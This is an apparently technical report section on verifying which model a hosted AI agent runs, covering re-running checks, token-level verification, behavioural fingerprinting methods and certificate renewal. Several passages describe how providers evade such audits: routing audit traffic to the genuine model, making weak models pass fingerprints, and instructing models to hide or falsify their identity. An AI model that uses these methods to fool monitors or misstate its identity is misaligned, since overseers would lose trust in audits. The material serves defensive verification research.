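### How repeatable nine models were

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* tested ordinary services without such engineering. It ran 100 prompts ten times each on each of nine models from seven providers, at temperature zero, and compared 15,120 pairs of answers. It reports 5,400 calls to the models, although this design implies 9,000. The main score is the share of character positions at which two answers match.

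| Model | Average match between repeated answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The highest score is 5.8 times the lowest. Answers from different models matched at 0.114 on average, and even Kimi K2.5 scored higher than that when its answers were compared with each other.

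Rounding may not explain the whole spread. The study reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other companies. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that such services distribute requests across many deployments that may compress the same model differently. This could have lowered the scores of open-weight models in particular, since many companies host them. The score is also crude, because one extra word near the start shifts every later character and can make two almost identical answers look unrelated.

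With such variation, a single re-run often gives the wrong verdict. The study chose the pass mark that maximised

J = 1 − (share of honest re-runs that fail) − (share of substitutes that pass).

The best value for the character score was 0.572, so the two error rates add up to about 43 percent. The paper reports elsewhere that only about 2 percent of substitutes pass. If so, about 41 percent of honest re-runs fail, and an honest agent would pass ten independent checks only about once in 200 attempts. That failure rate is an average over the nine models, and an agent running on Haiku 4.5 would do much better.

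Lowering the pass mark doesn't solve the problem. The paper suggests a mark of 0.10 for prose, but the average match between different models is higher than that, so a provider that had switched models would often pass.

The paper also tested smaller models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour. Re-running detected at least 90 percent of them in each of 357 test configurations. But these seem to have been easy cases, because the altered models' match score with the originals was only 0.057, lower than the average between unrelated models. The paper acknowledges that a more careful attacker might be harder to detect.

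### Comparing one token at a time

Karvonen and colleagues improve the comparison by having the verifier feed the prompt and the provider's complete answer into its own copy of the model, instead of generating a second answer. For each position, the verifier works out which token the model should have chosen given the text before it. An early mismatch then counts only once and doesn't cause mismatches in the rest of the answer. This is also faster than generating an answer, because the model can process all positions at once.

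The method also works when the model uses randomness, provided that both sides use the same seed, a number from which they generate identical random values. Let ℓ_i be the logit of token *i*, *T* the temperature and g_i the random value for that token. The model chooses the token with the highest

z_i = ℓ_i + *T* · g_i.

If the provider sent token *t* and the verifier's calculation favours token *v*, the score for that position is

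δ = z_v − z_t.

The score is zero if the tokens agree, small if they are nearly tied, and large if the provider's token is far behind. The verifier caps very large scores, averages over many tokens and compares the result with those from honest runs. In those runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

The tests used three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion weights and measured accuracy with false alarms limited to 1 percent. With 300 tokens, the method scored above 0.999 at detecting weights compressed to four bits, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Compressing only the model's working memory for the conversation was harder to detect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If each of the refund agent's decisions is 100 tokens long, the verifier would need three decisions to detect compressed weights and 10 to 50 to detect compressed working memory.

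Small changes are harder to detect when honest providers use different hardware. For the largest model, the basic method could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 once the honest runs included two types of GPU. One widely used software package also produced differences about as large as those from compressing the working memory, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest runs. A laboratory would have to make the same decision for the refund agent, so the manifest should list the approved hardware as well as the software that runs the model.

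A provider can also send compressed records of the model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading or writing text. Checking these records revealed four-bit compression of the model after only two tokens. But a shop could write "refund approved" itself, run the approved model over those words and send the genuine activations. Checking the tokens against the seed would probably expose this, because the model would have generated different words. The shop must not be able to choose the seed after reading the complaint, or it could try different seeds until the model produced the answer the shop wanted.

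*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also compares tokens under a fixed seed. It estimates how likely rounding noise is to produce each token, which helps a verifier tell honest mismatches from deliberate ones.

### What the verifier needs before it can re-run anything

Re-running requires a true record of the agent's inputs, including the complaint, the prompt, the agent's memory and the results from its tools. The shop keeps this record and could replace a complaint with one that justifies the refund. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* has the sender of each message sign a hash of it, so that the recipient can't change the message later. This works between agents that have keys, but a customer who fills in a web form has no key, so the shop could still invent the complaint.

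The same paper points out that one unverifiable agent undermines the checks on every agent after it. Suppose another agent summarises complaints before copy B reads them. Re-running copy B shows that it handled the summary properly, but the summary could still be false.

The verifier also needs the reference model. The laboratory can download open weights, but if a provider keeps its weights secret, it would have to check its own computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes tying commitments to the model's internal states and weights, so that a customer with modest hardware can check a computation without re-running the model. Some behavioural tests can also be run without a copy of the weights.

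A company may not want to show the verifier its customers' messages. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* offers a zero-knowledge proof that two texts match closely enough, without revealing either. For texts of 1,024 characters, the proof takes 174 milliseconds to produce and 1.3 milliseconds to check. It covers only the comparison, so the verifier must still trust whoever re-ran the model.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a flaw in an earlier scheme in which the verifier requested evidence about the model's internal state after the provider had answered. The provider could serve customers from a cheap model and run the advertised one only when asked for evidence. The proposed fix requires the provider to commit to a record of the model's internal features with each answer, before it knows which answers the verifier will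 check. This increased computation by at most 2.1 percent when the server handled 32 requests at once, and added 224 bytes per request.

### What passing *n* checks proves

Suppose the laboratory re-runs *n* of the refund agent's decisions and all of them pass. Let *p* be the share of all decisions that would fail if somebody checked them. If the laboratory picks decisions at random, each passes with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* pass is

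(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The laboratory can rule out any *p* that would make this result very unlikely, say with a probability below α. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = α and solving for *p* gives the largest share it can't rule out:

*p* ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*).

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* calls this the bounded divergence theorem. When *p* is small, the bound is close to ln(1/α)/*n*, which is about 3/*n* when α is 0.05. The table applies the bound to copy B, which makes 7,200 decisions in 30 days.

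| Checks, all passed | Upper bound on *p* (α = 0.05) | Deviating decisions that could remain in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | About 1,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 212 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 72 |

At up to 200 dollars each, 72 wrong refunds would cost at most 14,400 dollars. Re-running 300 decisions would add about 4 percent to the month's computing. The bound depends on the number of checks, not the total number of decisions, so a larger operator could get the same bound by re-running a smaller share of its decisions.

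The most important assumption is that the operator can't tell which requests the laboratory will check. If the laboratory always sends test complaints from the same account, the shop can give that account the approved model and everyone else a cheaper one. Every check would pass, and the bound would be meaningless. Sampling real decisions after the agent has committed to them is safer. Even with an honest operator, a fixed set of test prompts gives little evidence of how the agent handles unusual complaints that the set doesn't include.

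The formula also holds only if a check always catches a deviating answer. If a check catches one only with probability *d*, the bound becomes (1 − α^(1/*n*))/*d*. In an example from Guo and colleagues, each check has a 1 percent chance of catching a deviating answer, and the provider cheats on a tenth of requests. The auditor then needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of catching the provider.

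False alarms can also make an honest agent fail. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent per check, it would pass 100 checks in a row only 37 percent of the time, and 300 in a row only 5 percent. The laboratory would therefore have to allow a few failures, which loosens the bound, or pool many tokens into each check.

The bound applies only to the period the laboratory sampled, so it doesn't cover a model the shop switches to later.

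## Recognising the model from its behaviour

Re-running a decision requires a copy of the model, and a provider that keeps its weights secret won't share one. The laboratory can still send questions to the service and compare the answers with ones it collected earlier from the genuine model. This comparison uses a behavioural fingerprint, a statistical profile of how a system responds or acts. The method requires no special hardware or help from the provider, but it can only show whether the service is probably running the genuine model.

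### From reference samples to a verdict

For the hosted version of the refund agent, the laboratory would work in five steps:

1. It chooses probes, which are questions or tasks that different models tend to handle differently.
2. It collects reference samples by giving the probes to a deployment it trusts, many times over, because the same model varies from run to run.
3. It sets a threshold. Two samples from one model differ a little and samples from different models usually differ more, so the threshold goes somewhere in between.
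4. It gives the same probes to the live service.
5. It compares the new sample with the references and returns a verdict.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines three verdicts. If the closest reference is near enough to the sample, the sample **supports** the claim when that reference belongs to the claimed model and **contradicts** it when the reference belongs to another model. If no reference is near enough, the verdict is **unknown**, which can mean that the provider has switched to a model the laboratory has never sampled, or that the genuine model had an unusual run.

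Step 2 relies on a trusted deployment, which is a problem when the provider is the suspect. But the laboratory can collect its references on the same days it tests the agent. If the provider was already serving a cheaper model on those days, the laboratory tested that model. A later match would still tie the live service to the test results, although the model name in the certificate would be wrong.

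A simple quality test is a poor substitute for fingerprinting, because two different models can get similar scores. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models in regions where the developers don't sell them. One service sold as GPT-4o-mini answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9 percent and the real GPT-4o-mini 44.6 percent. Only a harder mathematics test separated them clearly, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 3.3 percent and GPT-4o-mini 14.4 percent.

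### Fingerprints from written answers

*LLMmap* (2024) introduced fingerprinting for language models inside applications. It sends a fixed set of questions chosen to bring out differences between models, and a trained classifier identifies the likely model from the answers. According to *One Token Is Enough*, eight questions were enough to tell 42 model versions apart.

Many services now block questions used to identify a model. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, ran LLMmap's eight questions through common safety filters. A filter for prompt injection blocked three, and a filter for attempts to bypass a model's safety rules blocked four. A filter for off-topic questions, set up in turn for 18 assistants such as a travel planner and a medical adviser, blocked 133 of the 144 questions asked across all the assistants.

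*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the audit as a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the trusted deployment and to the live one. Writing S(X, Y) for the average similarity between an answer from X and a different answer from Y, the test measures

gap = S(ref, ref) + S(live, live) − 2 · S(ref, live).

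If both deployments run the same model in the same way, answers from different deployments resemble each other as much as answers from the same deployment do, and the gap between the two similarities is close to zero. The auditor rejects the claim that the deployments match when chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The test requires no library of other models, but it can't identify the substitute, and a new system prompt can produce a gap as easily as a new model can.

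Zhang and colleagues measured the errors of both methods on six test services whose true models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services in 3 percent of checks and accepted substitutes in 5 percent. For Model Equality Testing, the rates were 4.7 and 18.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to substitutes whose answers are statistically close to the original's, such as a neighbouring version of the same model. The test covered only three substitutions, so these rates are approximate.

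Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, look at how answers change when the question changes. Their method, ZeroPrint, asks the model to complete a piece of code, then swaps a few words in the request for near-synonyms and asks again. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and a regression finds the matrix J that best fits

change in answer ≈ J · (change in question).

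Two models match if their matrices are strongly correlated. The idea is that a model's sensitivity to its input keeps more information about the weights than its output does, because the model's non-linear functions remove some of that information from the output. Shao and colleagues prove this for a single simplified unit of a network under an approximation, so the proof is only suggestive for a whole model. With 200 queries per model and false alarms limited to 1 percent, ZeroPrint recognised 36.6 percent of related models. REEF, which reads a model's internal values, recognised 63.4 percent.

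Shao and colleagues also designed ZeroPrint for a different purpose, settling copyright disputes, where a fine-tuned copy of a model should match its source. A certificate check should instead tell the two apart, because fine-tuning could change how the agent decides refunds and the laboratory tested only the original. A method that is better at tracing modified copies is therefore less able to help the payment company notice the modification.

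### Questions that suit the service

AdaptPrint, Li and colleagues' method, avoids the off-topic filters by using a second language model to write new questions in each service's own field, such as how to weigh price against durability in a product. Each question has to lead to a stable line of reasoning, because a request like "write a romantic poem" gets a different answer every time and a simple factual question gets the same answer from every model. Only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 questions failed the off-topic filter.

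The method then compares the service with a pool of candidate models in three ways:

- Each candidate answers the same question.
- Each candidate receives the first half of the service's answer and continues it, and AdaptPrint compares the result with the real second half.
- The service and the candidates answer a follow-up question, with the earlier exchange as context.

The last two comparisons reduce the influence of the hidden system prompt, because the candidates work from text the service wrote under that prompt. The final score gives equal weight to similar meaning and shared wording.

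Li and colleagues tested 12 target models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidate models to choose from. A single question identified the right model in 56 to 66 percent of cases, and three questions together did so in 80.6 percent. ZeroPrint reached 48.1 percent and LLMmap 36.6 percent when their references came from one general prompt. ZeroPrint rose to 78.2 percent when its references included many other system prompts, while AdaptPrint scored 87 percent on the matching test, with 12 candidates. This is encouraging for certificates, because the laboratory knows the agent's system prompt from the manifest and can collect references under that prompt.

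*One Token Is Enough* uses a method that needs far fewer resources. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The study gave 165 models ten such tasks, such as picking a number, a colour, an animal or the result of a coin flip, in four languages, producing 40 distributions of one-word answers per model.

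To compare two distributions *p* and *q*, it uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With *m* as the average of the two, and KL as the standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another,

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p*, *m*) + ½ KL(*q*, *m*).

The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model outputs "heads" 90 percent of the time and another 50 percent, their divergence is about 0.15. In the study, the median divergence for a single task was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

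An auditor can make the threshold stricter, which rejects more genuine services, or looser, which accepts more substitutes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine services rejected equals the share of substitutes accepted.

| Distributions used (out of 40) | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 7.3% |

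An audit with 16 distributions takes 240 questions and costs a few cents at most. But these rates come from comparing a model with itself, through the same mix of providers and over the same period. When a reference from one provider was used to judge another, the separation between genuine and false claims fell from 0.971 to 0.880, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The study also leaves out services that always reason before answering, because a number chosen after hidden reasoning follows a different distribution.

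Neither kind of question suits the finished refund agent well. Its system prompt may tell it to discuss only orders, so it might refuse to name a random animal. But the shop could check the model without the agent by sending the questions directly to the provider.

### Coding tasks as probes

An agent's actions also provide evidence about its model that answers to a plain question can't. While it works, an agent chooses which files to read, when to test a change and what to do after an error, and models differ in these habits. Wang and colleagues built LIDAR (LLM Identification from Decisions and Actions at Runtime) to recognise a model by these habits. The verifier runs a coding agent's harness on its own machine, connects it to the service under test and records everything the agent does.

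LIDAR uses three small coding tasks, each with two versions. Both versions ask for the same change to the code, but version B alters one circumstance.

| Pair | Task | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIFY | Fix a function that mishandles text made up only of spaces | Leaves it to the agent whether to test the fix | Tells the agent to run the tests and report the result |
| RECOVER | Run the tests, fix a function that recognises even numbers, and confirm that the tests pass | The tests run normally | The first test run stops with a temporary error |
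| RESOLVE | Make a function trim usernames and put them in lower case, without editing the tests | The tests agree with the instructions | One test requires the function to keep capital letters |

Each of the six versions runs in a fresh session, and the six runs together make one sample. In one round of VERIFY A, three models had the same bug to fix. DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it. MiniMax M3 explained its steps as it worked, looked at where else the code used the function, and ran the tests.

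The software turns each sample into 272 numbers. Of these, 144 describe particular runs, for example whether the agent retried a failed test without looking into the cause. The other 128 summarise all six runs with averages and standard deviations of measures such as how often the agent tested after editing. LIDAR records the results of versions A and B separately, not just the difference between them, because a model that always tests its work and one that never does would both show a difference of zero.

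To score a sample **x** against model *c*, LIDAR measures its distance d_i from each of that model's *n* reference samples (after moving them most of the way towards the model's average) and computes

s_c(**x**) = log [ (1/*n*) Σ exp(−d_i² / 2*t*) ].

The distance accounts for how much each number normally varies between runs of one model, so a difference counts for more in a number that is usually stable. The constant *t* sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The model with the highest score is the best match.

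Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They used three open-source harnesses and collected separate references for each one, because a model takes different steps under each. Each model had 15 reference samples per harness, or 90 runs. In the closed-set test, the right answer was always one of the 24 models, so guessing would succeed about 4 percent of the time.

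| Method | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDAR | 91.39% | 98.89% | 96.30% |
| Model Equality Testing | 77.08% | 81.25% | 66.67% |
| ZeroPrint | 62.50% | 66.67% | 41.67% |
| LLMmap | 44.58% | 56.67% | 56.11% |

The mini-swe-agent result is the most convincing because Wang and colleagues chose the features and settings on the other two harnesses and then applied them to this one unchanged. The lead on OpenCode is less certain, since the confidence intervals of LIDAR and Model Equality Testing overlap. Also, the three older methods were designed for direct questions, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to agents.

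LIDAR relies on many behavioural features rather than one telltale habit. On OpenCode, the most useful group of features supplied a median of 12 percent of the evidence for a correct answer, and it took 25 groups to reach 80 percent. Removing the RESOLVE tasks lowered accuracy the most, by about 7 percentage points.

LIDAR currently suits a software company that wants to check the model behind its coding agent. The payment company couldn't use it on the refund agent because that agent's harness is on the shop's machines. The shop or the laboratory could run the harness, but they would need refund tasks instead of coding tasks. An order lookup that fails once, or a complaint that conflicts with the written refund policy, might serve the same purpose as RECOVER and RESOLVE, but nobody has shown that such tasks would separate models equally well.

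### Models missing from the reference library

A closed-set test assigns every sample to one of the known models, even if the provider is running something else. A provider looking for a cheaper substitute can choose any model, including a new release, a private one or a fine-tuned copy. This makes the result of an open-set test, in which some of the models are missing from the library, more relevant to a certificate.

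For this test, Wang and colleagues put 16 models in the library, two from each family. They used four others to train a detector that decides whether a sample came from any model in the library, and kept another four for the final test. Those four came from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and GLM families, so the library contained other models from the same family as each of them. This makes the test realistic, since a provider might well replace a model with a smaller one from the same family.

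Correct acceptance is the share of samples from library models that LIDAR accepts and names correctly. False acceptance is the share of samples from models not in the library that it accepts as a library model. Balanced accuracy is the average of correct acceptance and correct rejection.

| Harness | Correct acceptance | False acceptance | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 75.83% | 15.00% | 80.42% |
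| OpenHands | 70.83% | 11.67% | 79.58% |
| mini-swe-agent | 72.96% | 12.33% | 80.32% |

LLMmap accepted 90 to 100 percent of the missing models, but the comparison favours LIDAR because LLMmap's detector was trained without examples of missing models.

The false acceptance rates are based on only four models. With 15 samples from each, a rate of 15 percent means nine false acceptances out of 60, and a fifth model that closely resembled one in the library could be falsely accepted much more often. Wang and colleagues also tried a different split of the data between training the detector and setting its threshold. This cut false acceptance to 2.5 percent but reduced correct acceptance to 58.75 percent, averaged over harnesses.

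AdaptPrint handles missing models with a simpler rule, naming the best candidate only if it beats the runner-up by a set margin. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off, as a wider margin rejected more missing models but also more genuine ones.

### Why most failed audits are false alarms

The meaning of a failed audit depends on how common substitution is. Suppose the laboratory audits 1,000 services with LIDAR on OpenCode, and 20 of them are running a model that isn't in the library. Assume the worst case, in which every false acceptance mistakes the model for the claimed one.

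| | Audit supports the claim | Audit fails to confirm it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed model is running | 743 | 237 | 980 |
| Substitute is running | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 746 | 254 | 1,000 |

Only 17 of the 254 services that fail, or about one in 15, are running a substitute model. If the laboratory withdrew a certificate after every failure, it would penalise 237 honest operators to catch 17 dishonest or deceived ones. A pass is more informative, since only 3 of the 746 services that pass are running a substitute.

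The general rule is

odds after a failure = odds before × (share of substitutes that fail ÷ share of honest services that fail).

Here the factor is 0.85 / 0.2417, or about 3.5. A failure therefore multiplies the odds of substitution by about 3.5, which raises them only from 1 to 49 to about 1 to 14.

The assumed substitution rate of 2 percent may be far too low for some markets. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 services from three resellers, and 11 of them (45.83 percent) failed the fingerprint test. If substitution were that common among the laboratory's 1,000 services, about 520 would fail, and three-quarters of those failures would be actual substitutions. A failed audit is therefore much stronger evidence of substitution by an anonymous reseller than by a large provider selling its own model.

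Some of those 11 failures may be mistakes. In four of them, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to save money would be unlikely to make that substitution.

The stricter setting doesn't solve the problem. It accepts 2.5 percent of substitutes and 58.75 percent of honest services, so nearly all 20 substitutes would fail, but so would about 404 honest services. Repeating the test helps more. If the laboratory audited the 254 failures again and the errors were independent, about 57 honest services and 14 substitutes would fail a second time, so about one in five of the repeat failures would be a substitute. The errors are probably not independent, though, because a model that closely resembles another is likely to cause the same confusion again. A failed audit is best treated as a reason for a more demanding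 check, such as asking the provider for a hardware quote.

### Providers that try to pass

All these error rates assume that the provider isn't trying to influence the result. Wang and colleagues tested two simple forms of deception on six models. In one, a hidden instruction told the model to suppress or change any statement about its identity. In the other, software edited the agent's final message by adding a notice, removing model names and tidying the spacing.

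| Harness and method | No deception | Hidden identity | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, LIDAR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenCode, Model Equality Testing | 83.33% | 83.33% | 16.67% |
| mini-swe-agent, LIDAR | 97.22% | 91.67% | 97.22% |
| mini-swe-agent, Model Equality Testing | 50.00% | 16.67% | 16.67% |

A few cosmetic edits to the text reduced Model Equality Testing's accuracy to 16.67 percent, which is no better than guessing among six models, while LIDAR still worked well. But the edits did not change the agent's tool calls, intermediate messages or code changes, which supply most of LIDAR's evidence. The result is therefore little evidence of how well LIDAR would work if a provider interfered with the agent's actions.

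Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't show that their method withstands deliberate imitation of another model, or selective routing, in which a provider sends audit tasks to the genuine model and other work to a cheaper one. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) uses GhostPrint to show that a provider can make a weaker model pass as a stronger one in fingerprint checks. A matching fingerprint is therefore better evidence against careless or undisclosed substitution than against substitution by a provider that has prepared for the test.

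Selective routing requires the provider to recognise the audit, and fixed probes make that easy. LIDAR's six prompts are public, including the function names. The laboratory can make recognition harder by using new probes each time. *One Token Is Enough* argues that an auditor can reword everyday questions endlessly, so a provider has no fixed list to look for. That is plausible, but the study didn't test whether a reworded question gives the same distribution. If it doesn't, references collected with the original wording may not apply.

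AdaptPrint avoids this difficulty by sending its new questions to the candidate models during the audit, which costs about 4 cents per service. This requires trusted access to the genuine model on that day, which the laboratory may not have if the provider is the only source. The laboratory could instead prepare a large stock of probes while it tests the agent, collect references for all of them, and use each probe only once.

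The checks should also look like ordinary traffic. A burst of 240 one-word questions from a single account is conspicuous, even if each question is harmless. For the refund agent, the laboratory could submit invented complaints through the shop's normal web form, from different accounts and at different times of day. The provider would then receive the usual system prompt followed by what looks like an ordinary complaint. The shop would have to keep these complaints from leading to real refunds without marking them in a way the provider can see.

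Even well-hidden probes can miss a provider that mixes models for ordinary reasons. Li and colleagues assume that one model answers throughout a session, and LIDAR assumes that one model produces all six runs. If a provider sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model, a sample may contain answers from both and so not match either model.

The laboratory can also require several tests to agree. Take the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, and suppose that the errors of LLMmap and Model Equality Testing were independent:

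| Rule | Honest services flagged | Substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either test fails | 7.5% | 0.9% |
| Flag only if both tests fail | 0.1% | 22.7% |

The real benefit would be smaller, because both tests use the same kind of text and a good imitation could fool both. Combining a behavioural test with hardware attestation adds more, because a provider would have to defeat two unrelated defences. Someone with a stolen attestation key can forge a hardware quote but can't make a weak model behave like a strong one, and a provider that has trained a good imitation can't produce a genuine quote for weights it isn't running.

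### Recognising the harness

A payment company usually can't question an agent and sees only the requests that arrive. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) worked under the same restriction in *Say Shibboleth*, which studies AI agents that break into computer systems. They built decoy services that look valuable to an attacker and used the requests each agent sent to identify its model and harness.

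To identify the model behind an agent, a decoy requires the agent to write something before granting its request. For example, the agent might have to write a record of a change before it receives a password. Models differ in wording, organisation and the details they include, so a classifier compares the text with samples from known models. Some decoys also request the model's name during connection, and the system uses that name if it looks valid. Across 15 models, combining the two methods identified the correct model about 90 percent of the time.

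Harnesses give themselves away in how they run tools:

- Some hide passwords in a tool's output before the model reads it. If the agent later tries to log in with the hidden version, the decoy knows that its harness does this.
- Each harness stops waiting for a slow command after a certain time, so a decoy can delay its reply and see when the agent gives up.
- Some harnesses run several tool calls at once, and others run them in sequence.

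Each observation rules out some harnesses. If *H* is the set of known harnesses and H_p the set that fits observation *p*, the candidates after three observations are

*H* ∩ H_1 ∩ H_2 ∩ H_3.

In a separate experiment with four harnesses, this identified the right one in 92 percent of runs.

Pasquini and colleagues also told six models to give a false name. This made the stated names useless, but the agents' writing still helped to identify the model. A dishonest shop would always claim to run the model named in its certificate, so the payment company should ignore that claim and rely on the writing and the timing.

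The payment company could use some of these methods by requiring a short written reason for each refund and occasionally delaying a reply by a few seconds. It would need reference data from the certified build, which the laboratory could collect during its tests. But the timing probes only distinguish between a few types of harness. If the shop edits its harness to stop enforcing the refund limit and leaves the time limits and tool handling alone, these probes will give the same result as before.

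### What a perfect match would show

A test that always identified the right model would make up for the missing weight hash in the hosted agent's manifest, but it couldn't distinguish copy A from copy B or detect that the shop had raised copy B's refund limit.

The system prompt affects the answers, so a new prompt might cause a mismatch. But most of these methods try to recognise a model under any prompt, and the better they do this, the less they reveal about a change in the agent's instructions.

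Zhang and colleagues audited three resellers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the fingerprint matched that model in all three cases. Yet on questions from a medical licensing exam, the resellers' versions scored about 37 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for Google's own service. The audit couldn't establish why. The resellers may have used different settings or added instructions, or they may have substituted another model without the fingerprint detecting it. In any of these cases, a customer who relied on Google's score would have been badly misled, even though the fingerprint matched.

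## Keeping a certificate valid through updates

Most agents change after the laboratory tests them. Suppose the shop edits the refund agent's system prompt twice a week, changes a tool once a month and moves to a new model every quarter. That makes 120 updates a year. If the laboratory needs two days to test each one, testing this one agent would take 240 days a year, and even minor edits, such as spelling corrections, would be delayed by two days.

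This is the drawback of exact binding, in which the payment company accepts an agent only if its current fingerprint equals the one in the certificate. Tolerant binding accepts a range instead, such as any model from the same family or any prompt with the same purpose. The shop can then keep working, but it can end up with a very different agent that still has the old certificate.

A hash can't define such a range, because correcting a comma changes F as completely as replacing the model does. The issuer has to define the range on the manifest's entries or on the agent's behaviour. It also has to decide which build to measure from. If each build may differ from its predecessor in 1 percent of decisions, 50 updates can change half of all decisions without breaking the rule. Measuring every build against the one the laboratory tested prevents this.

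### Whether an updated agent is the same agent

In BAID, an agent's identity is its program, which Lin and colleagues compare to a person's biometric features. Any edit to the code therefore produces a new identifier. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* applies a similar rule to tools, requiring new approval for any addition. The argument for strict rules is that test results cover only the program tested, so nobody has evidence about an edited version, and that the operator has no room to argue that a change was too small to matter.

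Lin and colleagues can accept such short-lived identities because they hold the owner responsible. They argue that an agent can't be liable, since the law doesn't treat it as a legal subject, so every agent must be bound to a person or organisation. Each agent's blockchain entry points to its owner's, and the shop remains responsible for version 1 after replacing it with version 2.

Under this position, an agent would lose its history after even a trivial change. A refund agent with two years of sound decisions would lose its record after a spelling correction, and an agent with a bad record could get rid of it by adding a space to its configuration file. The payment company could still trace both versions to the shop, but a large operator may run hundreds of agents with very different records, so identifying the operator would not show how a particular agent had behaved.

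*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) takes the opposite position, proposing a registry in which an agent's identity persists independently of its names, credentials, operators and hardware. The registry gives each agent an identifier of 20 random consonants and never deletes or reassigns it. The May 2026 version adds that robots need an identity that persists through software updates and repairs, as a person's does through a change of clothes or employer.

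This identity depends on keys, so whoever controls an enrolled key can act as the agent and enrol further devices. At the two highest levels of assurance, each identity also needs its own physical security chip or token, which makes it expensive to abandon a bad record and start again. The refund agent on a rented virtual machine would probably qualify only for the "virtual" level, where the draft does not claim that starting again is expensive.

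The registry's record has no field for the agent's program, so continuity means only that the same party has kept control of the keys. That party could replace a careful agent with a careless one, which would inherit the record. Drake leaves that problem to other services. The October 2026 version of Drake's draft forbids the registry from putting certifications, capabilities or reputation into the record, although certifiers can issue separate statements that refer to the identifier. The draft is an individual submission to the IETF with an intended status of "Experimental", and it expires on 30 April 2027. The implementations it lists include Drake's own organisation, 1id.com.

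The two positions can be combined, with one lasting identifier and a new certificate for each version *v*:

certificate_v = (identifier, *v*, F_v, *pk*_v, claims, expiry date, hash of certificate_(v−1), issuer's signature).

The payment company records its experience with the agent under the identifier and applies the laboratory's test results only to the build with fingerprint F_v. After a spelling correction, the identifier stays the same and the laboratory issues the next certificate. The shop can't escape a bad record by editing a file or transfer good test results to a build that the laboratory hasn't approved. The hash of the previous certificate lets the payment company trace the certificates back to the first version.

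This arrangement doesn't settle how much of an agent's past should count after an update. Under the May version of Drake's draft, when an agent moves to another registry namespace and gets a new identifier, reputation services should carry its reputation over at a discount. A payment company could do the same for updates, with almost no discount for a spelling correction and a large one for a new model, but the draft gives no method for setting the discount.

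Someone who identifies the agent with its program would discount the record completely after a change of model, because the new model made none of the past decisions. Others could reply that the record also reflects how well the shop chose, tested and supervised its agent. Each view is right about part of the record, so the payment company could count wrong refunds against the version and record the shop's conduct, such as how quickly it reports faults, under the lasting identifier.

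### From a change to a new certificate

An update to the refund agent could go through six steps:

1. **Compare.** The shop submits the new build with its manifest, and the laboratory compares this with the old manifest entry by entry.
2. **Classify.** The laboratory decides what kind of change it is from the difference itself, whatever the shop calls it.
3. **Test.** It repeats the tests that the change could affect and adds any that are missing.
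4. **Reissue.** Each copy that will run the new build generates a new key pair and gets a new certificate.
5. **Roll out.** The shop moves its copies to the new build in stages.
6. **Retire.** The issuer revokes the old certificates and records the reason.

The laboratory could use a classification like this one:

| Kind of change | Examples | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| No decision should change | Spelling, layout | Old and new builds on the same stored complaints |
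| Narrower powers | Lower refund limit, removed tool | Enforcement of the new limit; tasks that used the missing tool |
| Wider powers | New tool, higher limit, less human approval | New tests for the added power; all attack tests; all tests of actions that could combine with it |
| Different decision-maker | New model, fine-tuning, compressed weights | Everything |

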